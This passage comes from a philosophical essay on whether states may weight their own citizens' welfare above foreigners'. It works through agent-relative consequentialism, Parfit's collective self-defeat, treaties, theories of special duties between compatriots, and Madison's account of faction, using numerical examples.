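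This explains quite well why the English believe they should die for England, but less clearly why they would agree that Germans should die for Germany, since that belief doesn't help England win. Perhaps people find a general rule easier to teach than an exception for themselves. Either way, the explanation weakens the evidence for national duties without showing that there are none.

### Good for France's purposes, bad for Spain's

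Broad's position creates a problem for anyone who wants to be a utilitarian. As he pointed out, anyone who thinks the right act is always the one with the best outcome has to be impartial, because any other view sometimes requires an act that does less good than an alternative. A national utilitarian could accept this and say that a state's duty isn't always to bring about the best outcome. Or he could try to keep the link between right acts and best outcomes by making "best" depend on who is acting.

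Agent-relative consequentialists take the second option. According to Hammerton's *Relativized Rankings* (2020), Amartya Sen proposed the first theory of this type in 1982, and Douglas Portmore and others have developed the approach since. On Sen's view, the value of an outcome can depend on the evaluator's position. If a policy raises French welfare by 10 units and lowers Spanish welfare by 30, with w at 1/4, France values it at 10 − 7.5 = +2.5 and Spain at −30 + 2.5 = −27.5. The policy then makes the world better relative to France and worse relative to Spain, and neither government is mistaken.

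Mark Schroeder objects that this gives up what makes consequentialism attractive. Many people find it hard to see how bringing about the best available outcome could be wrong, and Portmore argued that agent-relative theories preserve this idea. Schroeder rejected this claim in *Not So Promising After All* (2006) and developed the objection in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’* (2007). Ordinary consequentialism has one ranking of outcomes, while the agent-relative version has a separate ranking for each agent and no overall ranking. It permits me to do what is best-relative-to-me, a technical term. Schroeder says that without some prior understanding of this term, we might as well replace "good" with "orange" and tell people to maximise what is orange-relative-to-them.

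Defenders have two main replies. The first is that we already talk this way. If a father lets his own child drown in a flood to save two strangers, we might say he should have seen that his child's death was worse from his position as a parent. The second is that an outcome is good if it is fitting to want it, and it can be fitting for a parent to want something that a bystander has no special reason to want. Hammerton thinks these replies keep the objection from being decisive. I can understand the idea that a father should care more about his child's death, but that doesn't yet show that the death itself is worse relative to him.

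In *Against Evaluator Relativity*, Donald Regan (1983) raises a similar doubt about Sen's main analogy. Sen noted that Mount Everest can be beautiful from the south and not from the east. Regan replies that both observers can be right because they see different patterns of light, but when a boy breaks his leg, his father and a neighbour are faced with the same injury. Regan also asks why, if many points of view are equally correct, each agent should act on his own point of view. If the answer is that the theory requires it, then the goodness of the outcome no longer explains the duty.

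Broad's option seems better for someone who cares about equal standing. If France and Spain share a ranking of outcomes, the French minister can tell a Spanish patient that her suffering is as bad as anyone's and that his office gives him other duties. On the agent-relative version, he has to tell her that her suffering is less bad relative to France. This version keeps more of the utilitarian structure, but it sounds much more like a denial that she matters equally.

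### Relabelling the nations

The strongest reply to the charge of favouritism doesn't depend on which of these versions one accepts. For two nations, the weights are as follows.

| Deciding government | Weight on the French | Weight on the Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | w |
| Spain | w | 1 |

If we swap the names "France" and "Spain" for both governments and peoples, the rows and columns both switch, and the table stays the same. The set of rules therefore doesn't depend on which nation is which. A rule that everyone must put France first would single out a nation, because both rows would read "1, w" before the swap and "w, 1" after it.

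The relabelling works only if all states use the same weight. If France counted foreigners at 1/2 but required Spain to count them at 3/4, swapping the two countries' names would change the table. The argument therefore rules out a nationalist who claims a discount on foreigners for his own country that he wouldn't allow other countries.

The swap test, by contrast, exchanges the two peoples' welfare levels but keeps the same deciding government. This exchanges the table's columns but not its rows, which leaves the table unchanged only if w is 1. The two tests disagree because they hold different things fixed. On the equal-weight reading of equal standing, each row has to give the two peoples equal weight, and neither row does. On the same-rule reading, it is enough that the table as a whole is symmetric between them.

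Regan uses a similar argument about two fathers, Jones and Smith, who can each help either Jones's son Tommy or Smith's son John. A rule favouring one's own child requires different acts of the two fathers if we describe their options as "help Tommy" and "help John", but the same act if we describe them as "help your own child" and "help the other child". Regan accepts that moral principles may have this form, although he rejects Sen's theory. But he points out that not every difference between agents can be naturally described in this way. A theory that required Jones to protect the wilderness and Smith to promote energy-intensive activities, for no reason connected with either man, would be arbitrary.

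However, the relabelling argument doesn't explain why a state should favour its own people. Suppose France had to give the Spanish full weight and the French a weight of w, while Spain had to do the opposite. Swapping the two countries' names would leave this arrangement unchanged too. The argument can show that national priority doesn't rank France above Spain, but a defender still needs a positive reason for each government to favour its own people.

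### When every state follows the rule and every state loses

Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, found a problem with agent-relative theories that appears when everyone follows them. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when we all follow it successfully, we achieve the aims it gives each of us less well than if none of us had followed it. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, quotes a version of the definition that requires this result to be certain, so a theory is not self-defeating just because people sometimes make mistakes or have bad luck.

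Suppose that France and Spain are equal in size and wealth and fish in the same sea. Each can subsidise its fishing fleet, but doing so raises its own people's welfare by 3 units and lowers that of the other country's people by 5. Both governments give foreigners' welfare half the weight of their own people's.

| Who subsidises | French welfare | Spanish welfare | France's weighted total | Spain's weighted total |
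|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only France | +3 | −5 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Only Spain | −5 | +3 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Both | −2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

If Spain doesn't subsidise its fleet, France's total is +0.5 if it subsidises and 0 if it doesn't. If Spain does subsidise, France's total is −3 if it subsidises too and −3.5 if it doesn't. Under the rule, France should therefore subsidise whether or not Spain does, and the same is true for Spain. When both subsidise, each nation loses 2, and each government's total is −2 + 0.5 × (−2) = −3. Both governments do worse by the rule's own standard than if neither had subsidised, which would have given each a total of 0.

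To find when this happens in general, let b be a policy's benefit to the nation that adopts it and c the loss to the other nation.

1. A government adopts the policy if b − w × c is above 0, which means that w is below b/c.
2. If both adopt it, each nation's welfare changes by b − c, so each government's total changes by (1 + w) × (b − c). This is a loss if b is less than c, which means that b/c is below 1.
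3. The trap therefore arises when w < b/c < 1.

In the fishing case, b/c is 0.6, which lies between 0.5 and 1. If w were 0.9, the trap would arise only for policies whose benefit is between 90% and 100% of the cost. If w were 0, it would arise for every policy that benefits the adopter but costs the other nation more. If w were 1, it couldn't arise, because b/c would have to be both above and below 1. The condition is the same for any number of equal nations if c is the total cost to all the others.

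The trap can also stop states from helping each other. In Parfit's Parents Dilemma, which Hammerton's *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (2020) summarises, each of two parents can save their own child from a smaller harm or the other's child from a greater one. If each saves their own, both children end up worse off than if each had saved the other's. Two governments could face the same choice if each held a drug that would do 3 units of good at home and 5 in the other country. With w at 0.5, each government values the foreign benefit at only 2.5 and keeps its drug, so both peoples gain 3 units instead of 5.

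A nationalist might answer that a moral theory can be correct even if people sometimes do badly by following it. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, disputes Parfit's view that no plausible morality could have this defect. But the answer is awkward for someone who defends national priority as one rule for all nations, because if the rule is fair only when everyone has it, it is reasonable to ask what happens when everyone follows it.

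### Parfit's remedy

Parfit proposed revising agent-relative theories instead of abandoning them. Where following such a theory would be self-defeating, he proposed that everyone should ideally act in the way that better achieves each person's aims. Because not everyone will, he added that each person should act this way if at least k people, including that person, will do so. Here k is the size of the smallest group whose members all do better by cooperating than if nobody cooperated.

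With two nations, k is 2, so France should give up its fishing subsidy if Spain will. With more nations, k depends on w. Imagine eleven equal nations, each with a policy that brings it 3 units and takes half a unit from each of the other ten. If foreigners count for nothing, a nation that gives up the policy loses 3 units and gains half a unit from each other nation that does the same. It therefore needs at least seven others to join it, which brings it 3.5 units, so k is 8. If foreigners have half weight, k is only 2, because the two cooperating governments also count the benefit to the other nine nations.

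Parfit's revision changes the theory more than it may seem to. Even when Spain is certain to give up its subsidy, France's weighted total is higher if France keeps its own. The revision requires France to give it up anyway, so France is no longer simply maximising V. An agent-relative consequentialist can avoid this conclusion by ranking outcomes in which enough states cooperate above outcomes in which they don't. Hammerton shows that this works, but considers the worry that it is ad hoc. One of his replies uses Parfit's idea that people often judge acts one at a time and overlook what a set of acts does together. This seems a good reason for the revision, although it also raises the question of why a government should consider acts together only when its own people benefit.

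The revised theory differs from global utilitarianism because it requires states to act impartially only where this gives each state a better result by its own weighted total. Suppose France lies upstream of Spain on a river and uses the water in a way that benefits the French by 3 units and harms the Spanish by 5. Spain has no similar policy to give up. A global utilitarian would tell France to stop, but stopping would lower France's total from +0.5 to 0, so Parfit's remedy doesn't apply. Like Bentham's equilibrium argument, the remedy gives most protection to nations that have something to offer or withhold.

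### Are treaties enough?

Perhaps states don't need a revised morality, because they can escape the trap by making agreements. Regan's version of the problem assumes that the parties can't make an effective agreement to trade benefits. If France and Spain can make a binding fishing treaty, signing it raises each government's total from −3 to 0, so the unrevised rule already requires them to sign.

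The rule doesn't require France and Spain to keep the treaty if they can safely break it. France still gains 0.5 by cheating while Spain complies, so there has to be a penalty. Suppose that after any breach, both countries go back to subsidising their fleets for good. France then gains 0.5 in the year it cheats and loses 3 in every later year. If p is the probability that their dealings continue from one year to the next, France loses overall by cheating when 3p/(1 − p) is above 0.5, that is, when p is above 1/7. If foreigners count for nothing, France gains 3 by cheating and then loses 2 a year, so p has to be above 3/5 to deter it. Governments that give foreigners some weight can therefore keep treaties going in conditions where strict national utilitarians can't.

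These calculations assume that each side can see what the other is doing, which is harder when there are many countries or the harms are difficult to trace. Regan identifies a further obstacle, which is that under an evaluator-relative theory, Smith should advise Jones to help Smith's child, even though Smith knows that Jones ought to help his own. French scientists advising Spain on fish stocks would likewise have a reason to recommend whatever suits France. Philip Pettit calls the general result a "moral civil war", in which people's duties set them against each other. Hammerton thinks this exaggerates the conflict, because common-sense morality forbids us to manipulate others into acting wrongly. A theory can include that restriction, but a government that lies whenever lying raises its weighted total does not follow it.

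A treaty's terms also depend on what each side could do without it. In the river case, Spain could pay France to stop. Since France gives half weight to what the payment costs Spain, it should accept anything worth more than 1 unit, and Spain's people would gain by paying anything less than 5. The countries can probably reach a deal, but the victims have to buy protection from the people harming them, and if they are too poor to pay, they don't get it. Treaties work well between equals with something to exchange, but for other nations they are useful only alongside fair rules and can't replace them.

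### People born under weak governments

The people of a poor country can agree that the weights are symmetrical and still complain that they do little for them. Suppose a rich government has money that would produce 100 units of welfare at home or 150 in a poor country with the same population, while the poor country's government can produce 5 units for its own people. With w at 0.5, the rich government counts the 150 units abroad as 75, so it spends the money at home. The poor country's people get 5 units instead of the 155 they would get if both governments gave everyone equal weight.

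People in the poor country give up a claim on the rich country's government, and in return their own government has the same permission to favour them. But this permission is worth nothing to them here, since a unit of welfare costs less to produce in the poor country and an impartial government would have spent the money there anyway. As in the earlier case of the health funds, the exchange is much fairer between equally rich countries.

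The relabelling argument misses this complaint because it moves governments along with their peoples. If the poor country's people took the rich country's name, they would also get its treasury. They might reasonably grant that a rich government would have served them if they had been its citizens, and complain that they are not its citizens. Similarly, if a school let pupils use only the books their families owned, the rule would be the same for everyone, but a child from a home without books would have nothing to read. Samuel Scheffler's distributive objection to special duties begins from a similar complaint.

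Stateless people do even worse. Every nation's column in the table of weights contains a 1, because its own government gives its people full weight. A column for stateless people would contain only w. A rule that each state should favour its own people treats peoples alike only if everyone has a state.

Defenders of national priority can reply that the unfairness comes from the distribution of wealth and power, not from the rule. Some parents are richer than others too, and we don't usually conclude that they should stop favouring their children. This reply is good but incomplete, because many societies limit the effects of parents' partiality by taxing rich families and paying for schools that poor children can attend. There is much less redistribution between countries, and the governments that would have to pay for more of it are the ones that discount foreigners' welfare. In the example,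 the rich government would refuse to transfer any money, even though the transfer would do 50% more good than spending at home. The rule can therefore help preserve the inequality that makes it unfair.

Formal symmetry also permits too much. The table survives relabelling with w at 0, and even at −1, when each state would count other nations' suffering as a benefit. A world in which every nation hated every other equally would be symmetrical, but it would be strange to say it recognised everyone's equal standing. Someone might answer that the same-rule reading requires a rule that protects everyone alike as well as binding them alike. But whether a rule protects people then depends on what their governments can do for them, so one has to ask whether people with weak governments could reasonably accept it, which is the question under the justifiability reading.

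Applying the same rule to every nation answers the charge that national priority treats one nation as superior, but it isn't enough for equal standing. A defender of the rule could add that states may favour their own people only if they also help other states become able to look after theirs. This would answer the complaint only if states gave that duty full weight, since a rich government could otherwise discount it along with everything else it does for foreigners.

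## Whether ties between citizens justify extra weight

A rule that every state should favour its own people may treat nations alike, but it doesn't explain why a state should favour anyone. Many philosophers look for the explanation in a tie that citizens share only with one another, such as a common identity or government. McMahan explains that such a tie could matter among equals because how I ought to treat two people of equal worth may also depend on how each is related to me.

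Strong feelings between citizens don't seem to be enough to justify giving one another extra weight. The philosopher Michael Slote, in *Utilitarians are wrong, morality requires treating people unequally*, defends favouring family and neighbours on the basis of empathy. But as McMahan points out, if caring more about some people were enough to justify putting them first, racists could justify themselves in the same way. A mother also still has duties to her son if she stops caring about him. Anyone who defends national priority by appealing to ties between citizens must therefore show that these ties give citizens a reason to care about one another, not just that citizens do care.

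### A shared national identity

David Miller, in *Nationalism*, separates what we owe to fellow citizens from what we owe to people who share our nationality. Fellow citizens cooperate, so if I benefit when you pay your taxes and obey the law, I owe it to you to do the same. Fellow nationals share an identity, and Miller thinks this relationship creates obligations directly, as friendship does. Shared nationality helps explain why citizens may set up a scheme of cooperation that excludes outsiders. It also allows them to support people in need without expecting everyone to get back what they put in, so Miller avoids the problem Goodin found with treating the nation as a club for mutual benefit.

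Miller argues that a relationship creates obligations of this kind only if it is good for people in itself and special obligations are part of what it is. Friendship meets both conditions, since being a friend involves being willing to go out of your way for someone. The relationship also must not be unjust by its nature, so members of a criminal gang can't claim special duties to one another. Whether nations qualify is controversial, because most compatriots never meet. McMahan adds that people usually acquire a nationality at birth, without any screening, so the national character they believe they share is partly an illusion.

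Nils Holtug raises similar doubts, and Miller replies in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* that shared traits only identify who belongs to the group. If all that Swedes had in common were a love of pickled herring and IKEA furniture, it would be bizarre for a Swede to rescue one drowning man before another because that man shared his taste in furniture. On Miller's view, a Swede rescues his fellow Swede first because members of their group have committed themselves to one another, and he would expect the other man to do the same for him.

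This is more plausible than an appeal to resemblance, but it makes the tie depend on commitments that some citizens have never made. The tie can be real for those who do identify with their country. Landesman (2012), in *Brock's Cosmopolitanism*, observes that many Americans felt ashamed of the abuse of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, although they weren't personally responsible for it, and that people elsewhere didn't feel this shame. However, the prisoners weren't Americans, so the example also shows that a national identity can make people feel they owe something to foreigners.

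Miller takes a similar view to Broad's. He thinks hunger is equally bad whoever suffers it, but that not everyone has an equally strong reason to relieve it. He imagines Ismail, a malnourished man in a refugee camp in Mogadishu. How strong a reason I have to send Ismail money may depend on who caused his hunger, whether other people will help him, and whether any of them have a special obligation to do so. A global utilitarian would already take account of whether others will help, because this affects how much good my money does. But she would deny that my reason gets weaker just because someone else ought to help Ismail, since he will still be hungry if that person does nothing.

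Miller combines priority for compatriots with a minimum for everyone. Miller (2005) holds that a state may not violate foreigners' basic rights, even to bring its own people large benefits. He defines the global minimum by a list of basic human needs rather than units of welfare, because he doubts that anyone can compare welfare across cultures. In a 2007 survey, 76% of Mexicans and 65% of Americans reported high satisfaction with their lives, although American incomes were about four times as high. When Holtug asked about a country that discovers a vitamin that lets people live to 400 and refuses to share it, Miller replied that the discovery would change what counts as a decent human life everywhere, so the minimum would rise.

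He is more permissive about help than about harm. In a pandemic with too little vaccine, he thinks a country may vaccinate all its own people who are at serious risk before it sends any abroad, even if some foreigners are in greater danger, but it may not vaccinate healthy young citizens first. Some of the foreigners who wait will die, though, and survival is surely a basic need. On the minimum-protection reading, a state could defend this policy only if the minimum it owes foreigners is mainly not to harm them.

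### A history of producing benefits

Thomas Hurka's *The justification of national partiality* (1997) asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family, which most people accept, or one's race, which most people condemn. Hurka's answer depends on how close the members of a group are and how much good their relationship has produced. Members of a family are much closer than members of a nation. But he thinks that in a country like Canada the two relationships have produced roughly equal good, because Canadians benefit about as much from living with the rule of law and public health insurance as they do from their families.

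Miller objects that these benefits are only instrumental, while much of the good in family life is good in itself. He thinks what matters is taking part in a community that produces such benefits over generations.

Hurka's measure also gives the strongest claim to priority to the people who have the most. If duties between compatriots grow with the good that their nation has done for them, Canadians owe one another a great deal, while people whose governments have robbed them for decades owe one another much less. This would be hard to justify to someone born in a badly governed country, who could reasonably say that she needs her compatriots' help more than Canadians need theirs. Miller's version does better here, because people can also take part in a struggling community.

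### Living under the same laws

Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel base their arguments on what the state does to its citizens, not on culture or history. In *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, Blake (2001) starts from the liberal idea that people should be able to direct their own lives. Laws limit people's options by force, so a state has to justify them to everyone who lives under them, especially the worst-off. A poor citizen can ask why the state enforces these rules about property and tax when he would have more under different ones. According to Blake, the state can answer him only if no alternative would have made the worst-off better off, which is Rawls's difference principle. A poor Spaniard can't make the same complaint about French property law, because France doesn't enforce it on him. But Blake thinks we still have to relieve absolute deprivation abroad.

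Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, argues that citizens are supposed to make their laws jointly as well as be subject to them. The state acts in their name and expects them to obey even when they disagree. Nagel thinks this combination gives them a claim against arbitrary inequalities in how the system treats them. He thinks everyone in the world has a claim to basic rights and to relief from extreme suffering, but he doesn't think justice requires economic equality between countries.

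Both accounts fit the justifiability reading of equal standing quite well, because a state does much more to its own citizens than to foreigners and so has more to justify to them. Both also include a minimum for outsiders.

But neither gives a national utilitarian the kind of priority he wants. Suppose two citizens have welfare levels of 8 and 2 under one tax law, and 5 and 4 under another. The national utilitarian prefers the first law because total welfare is 10 instead of 9. A follower of Blake prefers the second because the worse-off citizen has 4 instead of 2. Subjection to common laws gives citizens a reason to care how they fare compared with one another, which is different from giving a unit of a citizen's welfare more weight than a unit of a foreigner's.

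Citizens are also probably not the only people the state coerces. Klosko (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, points out that if hard bargaining in trade talks is coercive, as it seems to be on Blake's broad definition, then rich states coerce foreigners too. A border guard who turns back a migrant coerces her even more directly. Simon Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, shares Blake's commitment to autonomy but thinks egalitarian principles apply globally. Nagel's idea of authorship can rule out more of these cases involving foreigners, but Seglow (2010), in *Associative Duties and Global Justice*, warns that it may be circular. If citizens count as authors of the law only because they are citizens, their authorship can't explain why citizenship matters.

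Klosko also objects that Blake and Nagel don't explain why coercion calls for economic equality. The state could justify criminal law to a poor man by pointing out that it protects him from violence. Klosko says that in Blake's argument, economic justice "functions almost as a bribe" to make him consent.

Richard Miller gave a different reason for economic support in *Cosmopolitan Respect and Patriotic Concern* (1998). He distinguished equal respect from equal concern. A father can respect the girl across the street as much as his own daughter without being equally concerned about her. Miller argued that because citizens help to impose laws on one another, those who respect their poorer compatriots will want them to have good reason to go along with these laws, and will want to live with them in mutual trust. He concluded that equal respect for all persons supports putting compatriots first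 in tax-funded aid. This is a good reason not to abandon poor compatriots while forcing them to obey, but a weaker reason to spend money on comfortable ones, who would probably keep obeying the law without another subsidy.

### Producing public goods together

Klosko tries to connect citizenship with economic support more tightly. His main argument has five steps.

1. People can't live acceptable lives without certain public goods, such as law and order, defence and public health.
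2. A state can supply these goods only if nearly everyone cooperates, so it has to make cooperation compulsory.
3. People disagree about how to supply them, for example about whether to have a volunteer army or a draft. Since people are moral equals, everyone who has to contribute should have an equal say.
4. A vote is of little use to someone who works sixteen hours a day and has never been to school. An effective say requires education, some leisure and an adequate income.
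5. Compatriots therefore have to make sure that all of them have these things.

Klosko also argues that citizens should share the benefits and burdens of cooperation fairly. This could support more redistribution, but only of the part of the economy that depends on that cooperation.

The argument does not assume that citizens matter more than foreigners, and its third step relies on equality between persons. But although it establishes a duty, it does not show that this duty comes first. In 2006, income per person was about $43,500 in Sweden and $250 in Rwanda, so money that gives a Swede enough leisure to follow politics could do far more for several Rwandans. Klosko deliberately leaves open how to weigh the two claims. He also allows that a threat such as climate change could make worldwide cooperation essential, and that people would then owe something similar to everyone they had to cooperate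 with.

The four kinds of tie cover different people, as one can see by applying them to three residents or citizens of France.

| Person | Shared identity | History of benefits | Common laws | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign nurse who has paid French taxes for ten years but can't vote | only if she identifies with France | a little | yes for Blake, doubtful for Nagel | yes |
| A French citizen who has lived in Canada since she was five | only if she identifies with France | a little | hardly | no |
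| A Corsican separatist who lives in Corsica | doubtful | yes | yes | yes |

Klosko accepts this kind of result because he thinks we owe these duties to people as fellow participants in a cooperative scheme, whether or not they are citizens. A nationalist who wants to give extra weight to all citizens, and only citizens, would have to combine several ties and would still have trouble excluding the nurse.

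### The distributive objection

Suppose at least one of these ties does create special duties. In *Boundaries and Allegiances* (2001), Samuel Scheffler argued that we can't value a relationship for its own sake without seeing it as a source of such duties. But he also took seriously what he called the distributive objection, that special duties can further benefit people who are already well off, to the disadvantage of people outside the relationship.

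Imagine Anna and Ben are rich and Carla is poor. Anna has money that would bring Ben 10 units of welfare or Carla 15. If all three are strangers, she should give it to Carla. Now suppose Anna and Ben form a tie that makes Ben's welfare count double for her. His 10 units count as 20, so she gives him the money. Carla has lost 15 units because of a relationship she had no part in. She could form a similar tie with her neighbour, but as Seglow points out in a similar case, the neighbour has far less to give.

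Thomas Pogge and Diane Jeske reply that special duties should only add to the duties we already have to everyone. Pogge writes that special relationships can increase what we owe to our associates but "cannot decrease what we owe to everyone else". Jeske says that I must still give a stranger's needs the same weight as before. This doesn't help Carla if she and Ben need the same money, because only the ratio between their weights matters.

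The reply works better if we think of duties as amounts rather than weights. If Anna already owes Carla 15 units, and provides them before she does anything extra for Ben, Anna's tie to Ben does not leave Carla worse off. Scheffler objects that this still gives Ben a stronger claim than Carla, which is exactly what the distributive objection is directed against. But Seglow reasonably asks what is wrong with this if Carla has received everything justice requires.

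How much would be left for compatriots depends on what justice requires. If everyone has a claim to a decent life and no more, rich countries could probably meet it and still have a lot to spend on themselves. If justice requires narrowing the gap between rich and poor, Seglow thinks little may be left. Gillian Brock proposes that we may put our compatriots first once fair global institutions protect everyone's interests. Landesman worries that this condition is so demanding that it leaves no real room for national priority. That would matter a great deal to rich nationalists, but it is a weak argument to offer people whose interests nobody protects yet.

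Seglow's own solution is that citizens have duties to maintain their schools, health service and democratic institutions, rather than a duty to rank one another above foreigners. People in poor countries have the same duties to one another. He adds that a rich state might spend more per head on its own citizens without injustice if it also helped poor countries in ways other than transferring money. But that help also takes money and political effort, so the conflict remains, as Seglow accepts.

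### Special duties as part of equality

Scheffler concluded that equality and loyalty are in genuine tension and that we have to find a reasonable compromise. He rejected the idea that we must either justify our loyalties by their benefits to humanity or claim that our own people are worth more. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, also reject this idea but think that he put the tension in the wrong place.

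Abizadeh and Gilabert start from Christine Korsgaard's point that something can be valuable for its own sake and still be valuable only under certain conditions. The value of friendship, for example, depends on its place in a good life, which is why an abusive relationship doesn't create special duties even if the victim values it. Scheffler accepts this. Abizadeh and Gilabert argue that if friendship matters morally because it is part of anybody's good life, its moral value also depends on how it affects people outside it. If family life in some society systematically oppressed women, people couldn't defend it by appealing to the value of family ties. On this view, special duties come from equal concern for everyone's wellbeing, so equality can limit them from the start.

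This differs from Goodin's view because a special duty doesn't have to produce the best overall results. If Carla's poverty threatens her life, Anna's duty to Ben conflicts with her duty to help Carla, but both duties come from things that everyone needs. To weigh them, Abizadeh and Gilabert would ask how important Anna's bond with Ben is, how badly off Carla is, how large the gap between them is, and whether Anna is failing to help Carla or harming her. They suggest that some special ties may limit duties to help but have no force against duties not to harm.

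One could object that this only renames the problem. Carla wants to know whether she will get the money, and it makes little difference to her whether Anna is weighing equality against loyalty or one duty against another. Abizadeh and Gilabert admit that they don't say how much weight each duty has. But on their account, Anna can't excuse herself by telling Carla that equality and loyalty are separate values and that she happens to have chosen loyalty. If she appeals to the value of special ties, she is appealing to something that is just as valuable for Carla.

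On their account, we also have duties to outsiders. If everyone needs good relationships, we have a general duty to help other people have them, or at least not to prevent it. Similarly, the value of belonging to a working political community gives the French a reason both to look after one another and to help people whose own state has collapsed. A state would be inconsistent if it cited this value to defend its own priorities but ignored it everywhere else.

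### What a utilitarian can borrow

These arguments don't come from utilitarians. A national utilitarian who wants to use them has to decide whether the tie between citizens makes some outcomes better or creates duties that don't depend on the outcome.

If belonging to a nation is part of a person's good, as Miller thinks, a utilitarian can count it as welfare, just as he can count love, though this is a broader view of welfare than that of Bentham, who counted only pleasure and pain. But the Spanish benefit from belonging to a nation as much as the French do, so this benefit gives no reason to count foreigners for less.

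He could go further and say that help is worth more when it comes from compatriots. Suppose this adds 30% to its value. A French health fund can bring 10 units of welfare to French patients or 12 to Spanish ones. Treating the French patients is then worth 13, so the fund should treat them. But if the fund could produce the same 12 units by giving the money to Spain's health service, the Spanish would be helping their compatriots, and the outcome would be worth 15.6. The fund should then send the money to Spain.

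A utilitarian of this kind no longer counts only welfare as good. He still ranks outcomes the same way for everyone, so his view is a form of global consequentialism that values compatriots' mutual help wherever it happens. To restore national priority, he would have to say that French people's help for one another is better relative to France, which brings back the difficulties with agent-relative value. He would also have to explain why the tie between compatriots is worth so much. Miklós (2009) argues in *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice* that those who appeal to the goods that political communities produce still need to show how these goods could override outsiders' claims.

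The alternative is to say that France owes certain things to its citizens even when the money would do more good elsewhere. This fits the arguments about citizenship much better, and it keeps national priority. But the theory is no longer purely utilitarian, because adding up welfare is only one part of it. The right policy isn't always the one that produces the most welfare, even when citizens' welfare gets extra weight.

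Owing citizens particular things also differs from giving their welfare extra weight. Suppose Sweden has 100 million kronor to spend, and it owes its citizens schooling and income support that cost 60 million. It should spend the 60 million on them even if each krona would do five times as much good abroad. A government that simply gave foreigners half weight should send that money abroad if it would do more than twice as much good there. With the other 40 million, Sweden may have more reason to spend abroad than that government does. Once Swedes have what they need to take part in politics, Klosko's main argument gives no reason to prefer a new swimming pool in Stockholm to clean water in Rwanda, while the government that gives foreigners half weight still counts Rwandans' welfare at half.

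Someone could claim that the tie between citizens creates a duty to give their welfare extra weight in every decision. Shared identity is the most promising basis for this claim, because it isn't a tie for any particular purpose. But Jeremy Davis's *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (2021) argues that some relationships, including the one between compatriots, give us reasons to favour people only in certain contexts or with respect to certain goods. For example, I may have to cover for an ill colleague before I help a stranger with her work, but if both of them are drowning, it would be odd to save my colleague first because we share an office.

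## Why a nation and not a race, class or party

If a state may count its own people's welfare more than other people's, a party or an ethnic group might ask for the same permission. Suppose 55 citizens out of 100 support the governing party. It can pass a law that raises the welfare of each supporter by 1 unit and lowers the welfare of each of the other 45 citizens by 2 units. With equal weights, the law's value is 55 − 90 = −35, so the government should reject it. If the party gives non-supporters half weight, the value is 55 − 45 = +10, and the law passes. It would pass at any weight for non-supporters below 55/90, or about 0.61.

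This is faction-relative utilitarianism, and it has the same structure as national utilitarianism. Yet many people who accept discounting foreigners' welfare would be appalled by discounting the welfare of citizens who voted the other way. The 45 obey the same laws and pay the same taxes as the 55, and the government claims to act for all of them. A government that counts their losses at half treats them as second-class citizens.

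Once a party's leaders take office, they should serve all 100 citizens, because they spend money that all of them paid and enforce laws on all of them. The party could borrow the argument that a government should serve only the governed, and say that its leaders might owe their efforts to the supporters who founded it, pay its dues and chose them. That is a good argument about how the leaders should spend the party's campaign fund, but when they take office their client changes, as it did for the French trade negotiator who went to work for Spain.

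The party could also offer its opponents the same permission. "Each party should favour its own supporters when it governs" passes the relabelling test as easily as the national version does, but it can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose each party gives the other side's supporters a weight of 0.4, and each favours a law that gives its own supporters 1 unit each and takes 2 from each opponent. The party of 55 will pass its law when it governs, because 55 − 36 = +19, and the party of 45 will do the same, because 45 − 44 = +1. After one term each, every citizen has gained 1 unit and lost 2. An ethnic minority could do even worse under such a rule, because it might never govern.

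A policy can help one party's supporters without being factional. If most poor people vote for a workers' party, the party may raise benefits because money does more for the poor, while still giving rich people's welfare full weight. The party becomes factional if it would favour its supporters even when other people would lose more than those supporters gained.

### Madison on faction

The best-known definition of a faction comes from James Madison's *The Federalist 10* (1787), one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to support the proposed American constitution. Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest opposed to other citizens' rights or to the "permanent and aggregate interests of the community". He used "party" as a synonym, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's *Federalist 10*, but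 by his definition a party that respected everyone's rights and served the whole community would not be a faction. The party with 55 supporters is a faction because its law lowers the community's total welfare by 35 units.

Madison thought the most common and durable source of faction was unequal property, which divides creditors from debtors and landowners from manufacturers. His main objection to letting a faction rule was that it would judge badly. "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause", he wrote, yet legislators who vote on a law about debts are themselves on one side or the other. When a majority sets the taxes, every shilling it adds to the minority's share is "a shilling saved to their own pockets". So even a majority that meant to count everyone equally would probably underestimate the minority's losses.

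Madison was writing about factions within a country, but his definition also fits a nation if the community is the whole human race. A nation that gains 10 units by imposing a loss of 30 on foreigners acts against the aggregate interest, and its parliament is judging its own case.

His remedy works much less well for nations. He expected the majority to outvote a minority faction. To guard against a majority faction, he relied on size, since a large republic contains so many parties and interests that a majority will seldom have a common motive to oppress the rest. If the 100 citizens belonged to ten groups of ten instead of two parties, a law that gave one group's members 1 unit each and cost everyone else 2 would lose by 90 votes to 10. But foreigners have no vote in the parliament that decides whether to harm them, so national favouritism is in this respect more dangerous than party favouritism,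 although it is more respectable.

### Is favouring compatriots like favouring one's race?

McMahan places special relationships on a scale from the family, where nearly everyone thinks favouritism is legitimate, to race, where most people condemn it. He puts the nation somewhere in between.

Racists usually claim to value skin colour as a sign of superior character or intellect, not for its own sake. McMahan argues that this leaves them with a dilemma. If they favour people for their skin colour, they are relying on a real similarity that obviously doesn't matter. If they favour people for the supposed virtues, skin colour is a hopeless guide, because some members of their own race lack those virtues and vast numbers of people of other races have them.

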